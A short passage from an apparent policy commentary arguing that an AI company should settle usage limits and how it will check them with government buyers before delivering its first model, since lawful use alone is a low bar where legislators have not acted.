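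Thayer is right that a democracy should not leave these decisions to a company's terms of service, but lawful use is a low standard where legislators have not acted. Police in most American states may lawfully run a stranger's face through Clearview's gallery, and the government may lawfully buy the records that worried Amodei. The point about embedding is better taken as advice on timing. Once the buyer depends on the model and the supplier depends on the contract, the buyer will resent any conditions and the supplier will find it hard to insist on them. The company should settle the limits, and how it will check them, before it delivers the first model, while either side can still walk away easily.
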